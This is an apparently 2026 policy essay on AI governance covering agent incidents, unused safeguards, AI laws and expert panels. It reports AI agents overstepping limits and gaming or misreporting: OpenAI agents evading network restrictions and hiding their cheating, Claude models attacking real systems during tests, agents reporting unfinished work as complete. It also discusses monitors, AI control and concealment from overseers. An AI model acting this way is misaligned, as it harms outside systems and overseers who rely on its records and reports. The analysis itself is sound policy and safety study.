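In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue that the panel gave OpenAI an excuse and that the system did exactly what the company had built it to do. In their view, harmful shortcuts are the logical result when a company gives agents a fixed goal, removes the legitimate ways of reaching it and leaves its norms weak. They acknowledge that the panel's brief recommends several layers of protection, but say it focuses too much on alignment and technical controls at the expense of corporate liability.

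In *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, Singh (2026) discusses "delegated discretion", his and Samir Passi's term for an agent's freedom to choose how to carry out a task. He points out that OpenAI granted that freedom and set up the conditions in which the agents used it. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, warn that investigators who focus on the model's behaviour risk building the company's defence.

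These critics are right about responsibility, but that doesn't establish what caused the failure. A company chooses both how to train a model and how to secure a network, and can be answerable for a failure in either, so people can hold OpenAI to account and still accept that the models were misaligned. Tucker and colleagues say that training produces agents that take harmful shortcuts whenever the legitimate route is closed. If so, the tendency is a property of the model and will still be present when someone else uses it.

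Tucker and colleagues also object to how the panel interprets what the agents wrote. The brief reports that some agents risked earning no reward in order to benefit the group, and called this a "sacrifice". Tucker and colleagues answer that such text only reflects what is plausible given the training data and the input, and that nobody should infer motives from it. This is a good reason for caution about motives, but it weakens the rest of the brief much less, because investigators can establish from records of actions that the agents evaded network restrictions, whatever the agents wrote.

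Kapoor and Narayanan take a middle position. They agree with security practitioners that OpenAI's protections were inadequate, and say that known methods of AI control would have prevented the breach. These methods limit and monitor an agent so that it can do little harm even if it is misaligned. They expect additional funding to achieve more if it is spent on control rather than alignment. But they don't consider control a solved problem, and they call for research to help it keep up as agents become more capable.

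The panel is less hopeful and leaves open whether today's safeguards will work once agents can understand and plan around them. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether people will be able to improve the setting as fast as developers improve the agents. One summer's failures cannot settle that, particularly because OpenAI had neglected precautions that already existed.

Kapoor and Narayanan also acknowledge that they had paid too little attention to risks that arise while a company is developing and testing a model, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. Here the dangerous setting was the developer's own test environment, which no customer could have made safer. People who argue that safety depends on the setting often overlook this kind of risk because they tend to picture a hospital or a police force that buys a finished product.

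### Anthropic's incidents

Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of its own incidents describes a different mix of causes. The company had disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the tests to the internet.

The setting failed in two ways, by giving the models a way out and false information about where they were. A human tester given the same assurance might also have attacked a real system by mistake. Anthropic still judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued the task recklessly.

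Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in these four cases, whereas the agents at OpenAI tried to hide their cheating. "Misalignment" covers both kinds of behavior, but they need different fixes. A reckless agent that hides nothing leaves a record, so better isolation, accurate instructions and an alert monitor should prevent much of the harm. Those measures are less dependable against an agent that conceals its actions, because it tries to keep evidence out of the records people use to discover the problem. The comparison is limited because Anthropic was assessing its own models, while the panel could draw on an outside investigation of OpenAI's.

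### Teams of agents

An agent's setting increasingly consists of other agents. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) investigates whether models that behave well alone still do so in a team. It draws on the social psychology concept of diffusion of responsibility, in which each witness to an emergency is less likely to help because others are present. Sociologists have found similar problems in organisations, including the decisions that led to the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster.

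Srinivasan and colleagues gave agents software and consulting tasks and found that teams could act less safely than a single agent. Diffusion of responsibility accounted for much of the gap. Agents in teams checked less, and more often ignored problems or passed them on. Neither giving them a group chat nor having them criticise one another's work reliably helped. Naming one agent as safety lead helped, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification for the team.

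This study is clearer evidence that the setting matters than any of the breaches, because the researchers could change how a team was organised and observe the effect on its conduct. In a breach, it is hard to separate the effects of the model from those of its surroundings. A developer who had tested each agent separately would have missed the problem. The remedy was also a form of governance, because it made a named member of the team responsible for safety.

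It presumably works because the agents are willing to do the job. The agents in these teams were individually aligned, and the fault was closer to neglect than to malice. A safety lead that behaved like the agents in the Hugging Face case might help the others hide their cheating. Good organisation can make teams of well-behaved agents safer, but it cannot reliably make up for agents that work against it.

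### Who can supply the evidence?

A hospital that wants to use an AI agent needs to know about both the agent and the ward. The developer can more easily find out whether the model exceeds its instructions or hides mistakes, because it can run thousands of tests in many simulated settings, but it cannot find out whether the night staff read the agent's warnings. The hospital can observe its staff but lacks both the access and the expertise to look for hidden tendencies in the model.

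Developers already work on more than the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes a sequence of safeguards that starts with sandboxes during research, adds alignment tests and close monitoring when staff start using a model internally, and adds protections against misuse and misalignment after release. Qinghua Lu, a member of the UN panel, calls for "system-level assurance", which would cover the AI and the system around it.

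Someone still has to combine the two kinds of evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby want developers to let the people responsible for a risk see their safety evidence and add their own checks. The Knight Institute essay proposes that organisations deploying AI assess the risks of each use, with help from outside experts. For example, if the developer's tests show that an agent sometimes reports unfinished work as complete, the hospital can require a nurse to confirm each dose before the record closes. Without those test results, the hospital would have no particular reason to add this step.

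Even a careful developer or hospital will see only a few failures. The UN panel notes that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. If fifty hospitals each record one odd error by the same model, each may reasonably blame a local mistake. Only someone who receives all fifty reports can see that the model is the common factor.

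## Why do available safeguards go unused, and do legal duties change that?

Companies often leave known fixes unused, so finding a fault does not always prevent harm. Casper and Mindermann (2026) write in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods will not be enough "without stronger incentives and accountability mechanisms".

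Casper had already argued in 2025 that safety is an institutional challenge, but the document had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. It is also a technical research agenda, and people who write such agendas usually want to show how much depends on more research.

### The Grok images

The gap between knowledge and practice is easiest to see in sexual image abuse. Casper and Mindermann call the science there "comparatively mature". Developers can filter abuse material out of training data, suppress a model's ability to "nudify" people (digitally undress them in a photo), and run classifiers on its output. The main obstacles are a lack of common standards, slow adoption, and safeguards that people can strip out of a model.

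On 29 December 2025, the social media platform X began letting users alter photos of real people with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. According to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*, users could have Grok undress people in photos or put them in sexual positions. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, estimated that Grok generated 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 of children, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

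The center's researchers took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok made in that period. An AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The figure for children, 0.5% of all the images, is less precise because it rests on about 100 images in the sample, and sampling error alone could move it by about a fifth in either direction. In a separate New York Times estimate based on X data, *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) put the number of sexualised images of women at 1.8 million or more.

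X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January, but this did not protect people from those users. On 14 January, 16 days after the launch, X added technical restrictions on undressing people. It added them so soon that it evidently needed no scientific advance and could have done so before the launch.

The fix was also incomplete. Engadget noted that the separate Grok app reportedly still undressed people in photos. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that found explicit AI-generated content still on the Grok platform.

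Better adoption of safeguards would not solve the whole problem, because people also make abuse images with modified open-weight generators, which are unaffected by any changes X makes to Grok.

### Biological design tools

Some scientists use specialised AI tools to design proteins, drugs or genetic sequences, and a few of these tools could also help someone design a toxin or pathogen. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of 375 biological AI tools, only 3% of which had any safeguards. The figure appears to come from the research group Epoch AI. *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* (Villalobos and Atanasov, 2025) describes the group's database of over 360 biological models, fewer than 3% of which had safeguards such as data filtering or access controls.

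A larger survey, Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, found almost the same share. It covers 1,196 models, mostly released since September 2024, and finds documented safeguards for 3.2% of them. The survey also counts the most advanced large language models, 95% of which had safeguards, compared with 1.4% of the other models.

Many of the tools counted in the 97% could do little harm, and some may have safeguards that their papers don't mention. Bengio and colleagues cite another study of the highest-performing tools, in which 23% had high misuse potential. Of those, 61.5% were fully open source, so about 14% of the leading tools were both risky and freely available. That is a better measure of the problem than the 97%.

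Universities build most of these tools, so commercial pressure explains little about why safeguards go unused. An academic group gains credit when other scientists use its tool, and it probably faces no penalty if somebody misuses it. Safeguards can also make a tool less useful. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) reports interviews suggesting that safeguards on AI coding agents often block harmless biological work.

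Some groups could inherit protection from the models they adapt. About one in five of the models in Epoch AI's larger survey are adaptations of an existing model, and 58 of them build on versions of a single protein model, ESM-2. If the developers of such base models filtered dangerous sequences out of the training data, many tools built on them would start without that knowledge, although a skilled attacker could add it back.

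### Why a company may leave a safeguard out

Many AI harms fall on people who are neither the developer nor its customers. Economists call such harms externalities. Suppose a filter would cost a company $2 million a year and prevent $10 million of harm, of which the company would bear $1 million through lost customers and lawsuits. Society would be $8 million better off with the filter, but the company would be $1 million worse off. A law that made the company bear more than $2 million of the harm would give it a financial reason to use the filter.

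Markets reward safeguards that protect the buyer. Casper and Mindermann report that doubts about reliability and security are among the main reasons firms hesitate to adopt AI agents, so a developer has a commercial reason to stop its agent from deleting a customer's files. But when a stranger uploads a woman's photo to Grok, the stranger is the customer, and he may prefer the product without a safeguard that protects her.

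Competition adds to the problem even when a company wants to be careful. Suppose two developers are each considering two more months of testing. If both do it, neither falls behind, but if only one does, it may lose customers to the other. Each might accept the delay if it were sure the other would too. Bengio and colleagues describe the same trade-off between countries that see AI as economically and strategically important. A rule that binds all competitors can therefore help even those that already wanted to test.

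Developers also know far more about their systems than anyone else does, including what data they used, which safety problems came up in training and how the model did on internal tests. The economist George Akerlof showed in 1970 that buyers who cannot tell a good used car from a bad one will not pay extra for a good one, so sellers of good cars have less reason to offer them. Similarly, if customers cannot check which company's monitoring works, a company gains little by paying for better monitoring.

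Outsiders cannot easily close this gap by building their own model to study. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and Bengio and colleagues report that the cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. Companies also have legitimate reasons for secrecy, such as protecting trade secrets and keeping attackers from learning how a defence works. But secrecy can also hide weaknesses. METR thought less of Anthropic's monitoring after seeing examples that the company had withheld from the public.

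### The least protected model

One company's safeguards may protect few people if a misuser can switch to another company's model. Suppose three companies' models can give the same dangerous help, and they block 99%, 95% and 40% of attempts to get it. Someone who can use any of them will choose the third, so raising the first model's rate to 99.9% won't change that person's chance of getting help.

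The argument applies only once a model with weaker safeguards can do the same job. Until then, a company with the most capable model can deny people something they cannot get elsewhere, so its restraint offers protection. That protection usually ends when a comparably capable open-weight model becomes available.

Closed models have a short lead over open-weight models. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. He used benchmark scores from the firm Artificial Analysis. Epoch AI, using its own capability index, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. According to *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the lag was close to ten months in December 2024.

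General benchmark scores may make open-weight models look closer to closed models than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, which are harder for developers to train for. Someone misusing a model also needs it to have a particular skill, not a high average score. In October, Epoch AI estimated the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months, about twice Raschka's general figure.

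Six months is enough to be useful if defenders act. A company that discovers its new model can find serious software flaws can restrict the model and give software makers time to repair the flaws before an open-weight model can find them too. But publishing a repair can also help attackers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an October report that GLM 5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update.

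This argument is strongest for determined misusers. Most people who used Grok to digitally undress somebody were probably not determined, since the tool was already in an app on their phones and needed only a photo and a one-sentence prompt. Many would not have looked for an open-weight image generator and learned to run it. A safeguard on a popular product can therefore prevent a great deal of casual abuse, even though better-equipped people can avoid it.

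### What companies do voluntarily

In 2023 the White House persuaded 15 companies to make eight commitments on AI, such as testing their models before release and protecting the weights from theft. Apple joined in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence that each of the 16 companies had met them by the end of 2024.

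The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

A zero means only that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence, so the company may still have acted. It may have good reasons not to describe how it guards its weights. Other scores were too generous. The commitment on watermarks and other marks of origin had the highest average, 92%, partly because companies that made no image or audio models automatically received full scores.

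The individual indicators fit the economic explanation well. Every company reported what its models could do, which also serves as advertising. None met the indicator on helping citizens understand the technology. All 16 received credit for joining a forum where companies could share information, which costs a company much less than telling a government about its problems. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements with the US government that met the standard for sharing information with it.

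The study cannot show whether the promises changed how companies behaved. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69%, and the next eight averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' existing practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, voluntary commitments mostly attract the companies that need them least. The White House also did not set up a system to check whether companies kept their promises.

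### Safety frameworks

Safety frameworks are more detailed than the White House commitments, but their risk levels and responses differ from company to company. In the versions that Bengio and colleagues compared in early 2026, Meta promised not to release a model it rated "high" risk and to stop developing one it rated "critical". For its highest risk score, NVIDIA called for a detailed assessment and approval by an independent committee, and gave its own AI ethics committee as an example.

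The frameworks have affected at least some releases, including the models that got extra protections against biological misuse in 2025. But each company generally sets its own thresholds, runs the tests and judges the results. Bengio and colleagues found few outside assessments of whether companies follow their frameworks, and no standard external audit. The frameworks also don't usually state an explicit numerical limit on risk.

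Most of these frameworks concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and highly autonomous AI. Bengio and colleagues note that sexual images made without consent receive less emphasis. The xAI framework in their comparison covered malicious use, including weapons and cyberattacks, and loss of control. A company can fully comply with a framework like that and still release a feature that creates fake nude images of real people.

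### Anthropic's training delay

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also stopped the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved.

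The delay shows that a leading company can slow down without a legal order, even with rivals close behind. Its effect on the wider risk may be very small. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of its length. Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research during the delay, and the announcement does not bind any other company.

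That estimate comes from a model of AI progress, not a measurement. It also doesn't show whether the delay will achieve its stated purpose. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to secure its systems and correct a flaw in training, the next model could be safer even if it arrives at almost the same time. To judge whether it is safer, outsiders would need to know what Anthropic changed and whether the changes worked, and the company controls most of that information.

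### What three laws require

A law can impose the same requirements on willing and unwilling companies. The European Union, California and South Korea each have a law that covers general-purpose AI, but the duties and penalties differ widely.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | South Korea's framework act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main companies covered | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most powerful | Developers of the largest models, with most duties for those earning over $500 million a year | Providers of generative AI and of "high-impact" AI in critical sectors |
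| Central duty | Document models; for the most powerful, also assess and reduce serious risks | Publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents | Tell users about AI; manage risks in high-impact uses |
| Enforcer | European Commission, through its AI Office | State attorney general | Ministry of Science and ICT |
| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | 30 million won, roughly $20,000 |

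The EU AI Act goes furthest. Its duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine providers a year later. Providers must document their models, give information to firms that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Providers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks they find, secure the models and report serious incidents.

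A company that does not sign the Code of Practice must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does. Bengio and colleagues' December 2025 list of signatories includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but not Meta.

SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires disclosure. A large developer must publish its safety framework, follow it, and publish a report when it releases a new frontier model. It must also report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, and the law protects employees who report serious dangers. However, the law sets no acceptable level of risk and requires no particular filter or training method, so each company decides what to promise in its framework, and the law makes those promises enforceable.

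South Korea's act also took effect in January 2026. Companies must tell people when they are dealing with generative AI and label its output. Those that provide AI for high-impact uses, such as health care and energy, must manage the risks, maintain human oversight and be able to explain results as far as technically possible. Further risk-management duties apply to the most computationally demanding models. The ministry said it would delay fines for at least the first year, so the law's early effect depends on guidance and on companies' wish to avoid trouble later.

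Fines in California and South Korea are unlikely to deter a large company on their own. For any developer large enough to fall under SB 53's main duties, a $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of yearly revenue. Publicity, lawsuits and the attention of other regulators may matter more. In the EU, a fine of 3% of worldwide turnover could outweigh the cost of many safeguards if companies expect the Commission to impose it.

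### Have legal duties changed conduct?

Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that it was too early to assess in detail how these requirements would affect companies' practices or the resulting risks. Little time has passed since then. Safety frameworks published in 2026 are also weak evidence that SB 53 works, because many developers already had one before the law applied.

Changes in less convenient behaviour would be better evidence. For example, researchers could repeat Wang and colleagues' scoring to see whether more companies now give governments private information about risks. They could also compare companies just above and just below a law's threshold. If both groups improved equally, something other than the law would probably be responsible.

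The Grok case offers some evidence about legal duties, though under different laws. The EU's Digital Services Act and the UK's Online Safety Act already required large platforms to deal with illegal content. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, argues that the EU law's rules on systemic risk should have helped prevent the scandal. X launched the feature anyway, so these legal duties were not enough to prevent the launch.

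Enforcement may have had more effect. In January the UK regulator Ofcom opened an investigation that could lead to a fine of £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). X added its technical restrictions within days. But public anger was also intense by then, so we can't tell from the timing how much each influenced X.

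The formal process has been much slower than the harm. Grok produced its estimated 3 million images in 11 days, while Ofcom (2026) was still issuing updates on the investigation in mid-October. The delay matters for deterrence as well as for the victims. If a company believes it has a 5% chance of paying a fine of 10% of revenue, the expected cost is 0.5% of revenue. A fine that is years away will have even less influence on a decision about next week's launch.

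Regulators have since turned to more specific duties. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned technology firms that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes. An EU ban on AI nudification tools took effect in the first week of December. A specific ban is easier to enforce than a general duty to reduce systemic risk, because an inspector can test whether a tool generates nude images of people. Vergnolle still asks whether Europe needs more rules or should first enforce those it has. The Grok case supports enforcing existing rules faster, but clearer new rules can also help by shortening investigations.

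### Cost, delay and compliance on paper

Safeguards and paperwork cost money, and small developers have less revenue to pay for them. Lawmakers have responded by placing the heaviest duties on the largest companies or models, which keeps costs down but can exempt the least protected models. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, and SB 53 starts at 10^26. In Epoch AI's larger survey, the known figures for specialised biological models go no higher than about 10^24, so all of those models fall below the EU's ordinary threshold, although the Commission can designate a smaller model.

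Lowering the threshold would cover many harmless tools and the university groups that build them. A narrower rule could apply to tools of any size that can design dangerous pathogens or toxins. It would be less burdensome overall, but somebody would have to decide which tools qualify, and careless tests could reveal dangerous information.

Critics also worry that legal duties will delay useful products. The concern is justified in cybersecurity, where Bengio and colleagues warn that broad restrictions can slow down defensive tools as well as attacks. A strict country might also lose companies to a more lenient one. However, the EU's duties apply to any company that puts a model on the EU market, so a company that moves its headquarters elsewhere must still comply unless it gives up its European customers. A company also loses less market share when a delay applies to all its competitors than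 when it delays alone.

The hardest objection to answer is that companies may comply only on paper. Wang and colleagues had to give every company credit for belonging to an information-sharing forum, although it was unclear whether the forum shared information about risks. A legal duty can produce the same result. Under SB 53, a developer risks a penalty for breaking a promise, but a breach is harder to catch when the promise is vague, so the law could encourage companies to promise less.

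Wang and colleagues recommend commitments that state a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. They also suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, saying what they did and whether they would have done it without the commitment. A law could require both and set a minimum standard for all frameworks. Inspectors would then have to check companies' practices as well as their documents, for example by confirming that a company runs its filters on all of its traffic. Anthropic failed to run its filters on its contractors' chats.

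## Should expert panels tell governments what to do?

Lawmakers who impose duties on AI companies need to know how dangerous the models are and how well the safeguards work. Few can judge the research, so they rely on experts. The International AI Safety Report and the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI now summarise the evidence for them. Yoshua Bengio chairs the first and co-chairs the second. Neither recommends policies. Defenders of this restraint think it makes the evidence easier for rival governments to accept. Critics think it causes delay and can favour some policies without anyone admitting it.

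### How the two panels work

A team of more than 30 people wrote the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report. Bengio, as chair, has ultimate responsibility for it. Outside specialists read early drafts, and a later draft went to senior researchers, companies, civil society groups, and an advisory panel of experts nominated by governments and international organisations. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta took part in the review, so they could comment on an assessment of their own products. The writers decided which comments to accept. The panel gave technical feedback but could not veto the text.

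More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers. The published list includes China, India and the EU, but not the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based. Under the procedures the UK government set out in *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), contributors should work towards consensus and explain where and why experts disagree, and the report can note dissenting views.

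The UN panel has a firmer legal basis. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) established it with 40 experts, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and none may work for the UN. Candidates must disclose conflicts of interest. One co-chair must come from a developed country and the other from a developing one, and the members chose Bengio, of Canada, and the journalist Maria Ressa, of the Philippines. The panel covers only non-military AI and must produce one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year.

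The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report in July. The panel (2026) describes holding one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. The report represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. That disclaimer does not identify which findings the members disagreed about.

### The climate panel's rule

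The United Nations University's *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (2025) notes that people often compare the UN panel with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). When the UN set up the IPCC in 1988, it asked for a "comprehensive review and recommendations", as the Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani writes in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025). The IPCC's rule is now that its reports should be relevant to policy but not prescribe it.

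Under this rule, scientists may describe the consequences of a choice but may not make it. In 2018, for example, the IPCC reported that keeping global warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot would mean cutting carbon dioxide emissions by about 45% from 2010 levels by 2030 and reaching net zero around 2050. It did not tell governments to aim for 1.5°C, a limit they had already agreed to pursue in the 2015 Paris Agreement. A minister who accepted both the goal and the science knew roughly what to do without instructions from the IPCC.

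IPCC authors try to reach agreement through discussion rather than by voting. They express any remaining uncertainty in standard terms that correspond to numerical ranges. "Likely", for instance, means a probability of at least 66%. Governments then approve the summary for policymakers line by line. Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* calls this the IPCC's sharpest independence problem, because governments can weaken sentences they dislike. But approving a sentence also makes it harder for a government to dismiss it later. Neither of the AI bodies has an equivalent approval step.

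| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Emerging risks from general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI | Climate science, impacts and responses |
| Who chooses the experts | The chair leads the writers; governments nominate advisers | The General Assembly appoints members from the Secretary-General's list | Governments and organisations nominate; a bureau of experts selects |
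| Governments' power over the text | Their nominees comment on drafts | None in the founding resolution | They review drafts and approve the summary |
| Usual interval | One year, with shorter updates | One year, with briefs on single topics | Six to seven years |

In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. named different ways of advising governments. An issue advocate uses expertise to argue for one option. An honest broker of policy alternatives sets out the range of options so that decision-makers can choose according to their own values. Suppose a minister wants to reduce fraud that uses cloned voices. An advocate might argue for compulsory watermarks. An honest broker would compare watermarks with stricter identity checks at banks, liability for developers and leaving the law alone, and would say who would pay for each.

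Pielke objected to what he called stealth advocacy, in which experts present their own preference as if it followed from the science. He had no objection to experts advocating openly.

He also thought the right role depended on the problem. If a tornado is approaching, everybody in the building wants to survive, so a forecaster who tells them to go to the basement is not imposing her values. But no scientific finding could settle the debate on abortion. AI policy includes both kinds of problem. An expert who finds a serious flaw in software that hospitals use can tell them to fix it, but the same expert has no special authority to decide how much medical research a society should delay to make a man-made epidemic less likely.

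### The case for restraint

Governments that disagree about policy may still agree on facts. The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) argues that the UN panel will let countries with different views on managing risk start from a shared understanding. It describes technical consensus as necessary before any global commitment to protect people from AI. If the panel recommended licences for powerful models, a government that opposed licensing would have a reason to dispute the panel's evidence too.

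The United States objected to the UN panel even though the panel cannot make recommendations. According to the Inquirer, a US representative said that the country "will not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes might influence, and criticised how the UN had picked the members. Two Americans sit on the panel, but they don't represent their government. A panel that made recommendations would probably have met more opposition, though nobody can test this.

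A more fundamental argument for restraint is that facts alone don't determine how much risk to accept. Suppose a panel agrees that releasing a model would save 2,000 lives through faster drug research but create a one-in-1,000 chance of an epidemic that kills a million people. The expected number of deaths is 1,000, so a government that counted only expected lives would allow the release. Another government might refuse because it gives extra weight to a disaster the country could not recover from. A third might object that the patients who would benefit and the people who would die live in different places. None of these governments has made a factual mistake. Better research could improve the one-in-1,000 estimate, but somebody would still have to decide whether the risk was acceptable.

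For now, the company that developed a model usually decides how much risk is acceptable. Bengio and colleagues report that there is no established way to validate developers' decisions to accept a risk before release, and that acceptable levels of risk may vary between regions. If neither a panel nor a government sets a limit, the developer sets one in practice by releasing the model.

This gives governments a strong reason to act, but it doesn't follow that the panel should choose the limit for them. Experts in machine learning know more than ministers about how a model might fail, but they have no better claim to decide how much danger other people should live with. Voters also cannot remove them if they choose badly.

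### The cost of waiting

The evidence dilemma makes restraint harder to defend, because a government that waits for clear evidence may act too late. Suppose a rule would cost $1 billion a year, and there is a 10% chance that the danger it addresses is real. If it is real, each year without the rule causes $20 billion of harm. Researchers could settle the question in a year, but waiting for them has an expected cost of $2 billion, twice the cost of the rule. The government should therefore act now, even though the danger is probably not real. If the chance were only 4%, waiting would have an expected cost of $800 million and would be the better choice.

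The calculation assumes that the rule prevents all of the harm and that the government repeals it if the danger proves not to exist. Rules often stay in force after the reasons for them are gone, so acting early has greater drawbacks than the example suggests. A panel could still publish estimates of this kind, including the harm from delay, without recommending the rule. The evidence dilemma is therefore a reason for panels to do more than list what researchers have proved, but it does not by itself require them to tell governments what to do.

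In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) object more directly to waiting for more evidence. They agree that evidence is indispensable, but argue that a government that demands too much of it before acting will neglect certain risks, because the available evidence is biased.

One source of bias is that companies choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, the company fixed the immediate problems but never published a report on what had caused them. Researchers also tend to study what they can easily measure. They can detect a model's openly hostile statements about an ethnic group much more easily than subtle differences in how it describes people.

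A good safety record can also mislead. The space shuttle *Challenger* completed nine missions before it broke apart on its tenth, and Casper and colleagues say those successes contributed to engineers' neglect of safety warnings. Even if each flight had a 7% chance of ending in disaster, a shuttle would have about a 50% chance of completing nine.

They also compare today's debate with those about tobacco and fossil fuels, in which industries delayed regulation by insisting that the science was unsettled. They quote a doctor who told the US Congress in 1965 to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence", alongside a similar passage from a 2024 letter by members of Congress opposing a California AI bill. The resemblance is a reason to ask who benefits from delay, but it cannot show that the people asking for evidence about AI are wrong, because someone who sincerely doubted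 a risk would use much the same words as someone paid to deny it.

Casper and colleagues' proposal depends on distinguishing substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that limited understanding can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing evidence.

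Casper and colleagues list 15 goals for AI regulation. For example, governments could require developers to register their most advanced models, report serious incidents and allow independent risk assessments. Courts could compare a company's safety documents with those of its competitors. In February 2025, Casper and colleagues examined seven jurisdictions and judged that the EU fully met nine of the goals, while the UK and the United States each met one. None of the seven fully required independent risk assessments. California has since adopted rules on incident reporting and whistleblowers through SB 53.

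Casper and colleagues call the risk that registration thresholds would burden the wrong companies "practically negligible" compared with the dangers of AI. They may underestimate the cost to small developers if legislators adopt many such rules at once. Companies can also meet the requirements without revealing much. But a reporting duty is less burdensome than a ban and easier to repeal. It also requires less agreement about values, since two governments with very different risk tolerances could both want to know how often AI agents break into outside systems.

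### The reply from the evidence-based side

Casper and colleagues direct much of their criticism at *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by 17 researchers. They complain that its goals are too vague to act on and that it did not disclose five researchers' ties to for-profit companies. Such ties are a reason to read an argument carefully, but they don't show that it is wrong.

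Bommasani, the article's lead author, acknowledges in his 2025 paper that evidence and consensus often emerge slowly, and that governments have sometimes made important policy without consulting scientists. He thinks it is better to pursue evidence and consensus "aggressively" so that governments don't have to do this. In his view, researchers already produce evidence on AI, and the International AI Safety Report is the best available synthesis of it, but nobody has a proper process for turning that evidence into scientific consensus on policy.

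Bommasani wants NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference with more than 16,000 in-person attendees in 2024, to take on this job. The conference could borrow the IPCC's methods, starting with small pilots, and tell policymakers which measures are technically feasible and backed by good research. He wrote most of the paper before the UN panel existed and thought the panel's function was still unclear.

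His plan would go further than either panel does now, because saying that most experts consider a measure well supported comes close to recommending it. He partly concedes one weakness, which is that NeurIPS depends heavily on money from the AI industry and many attendees work for it. Bommasani believes the organisers can manage these conflicts much as they do when choosing reviewers for papers. A reviewer with a conflict can hand a paper to somebody else, but if much of the field has ties to the companies that a policy would affect, there may not be enough independent experts to take over.

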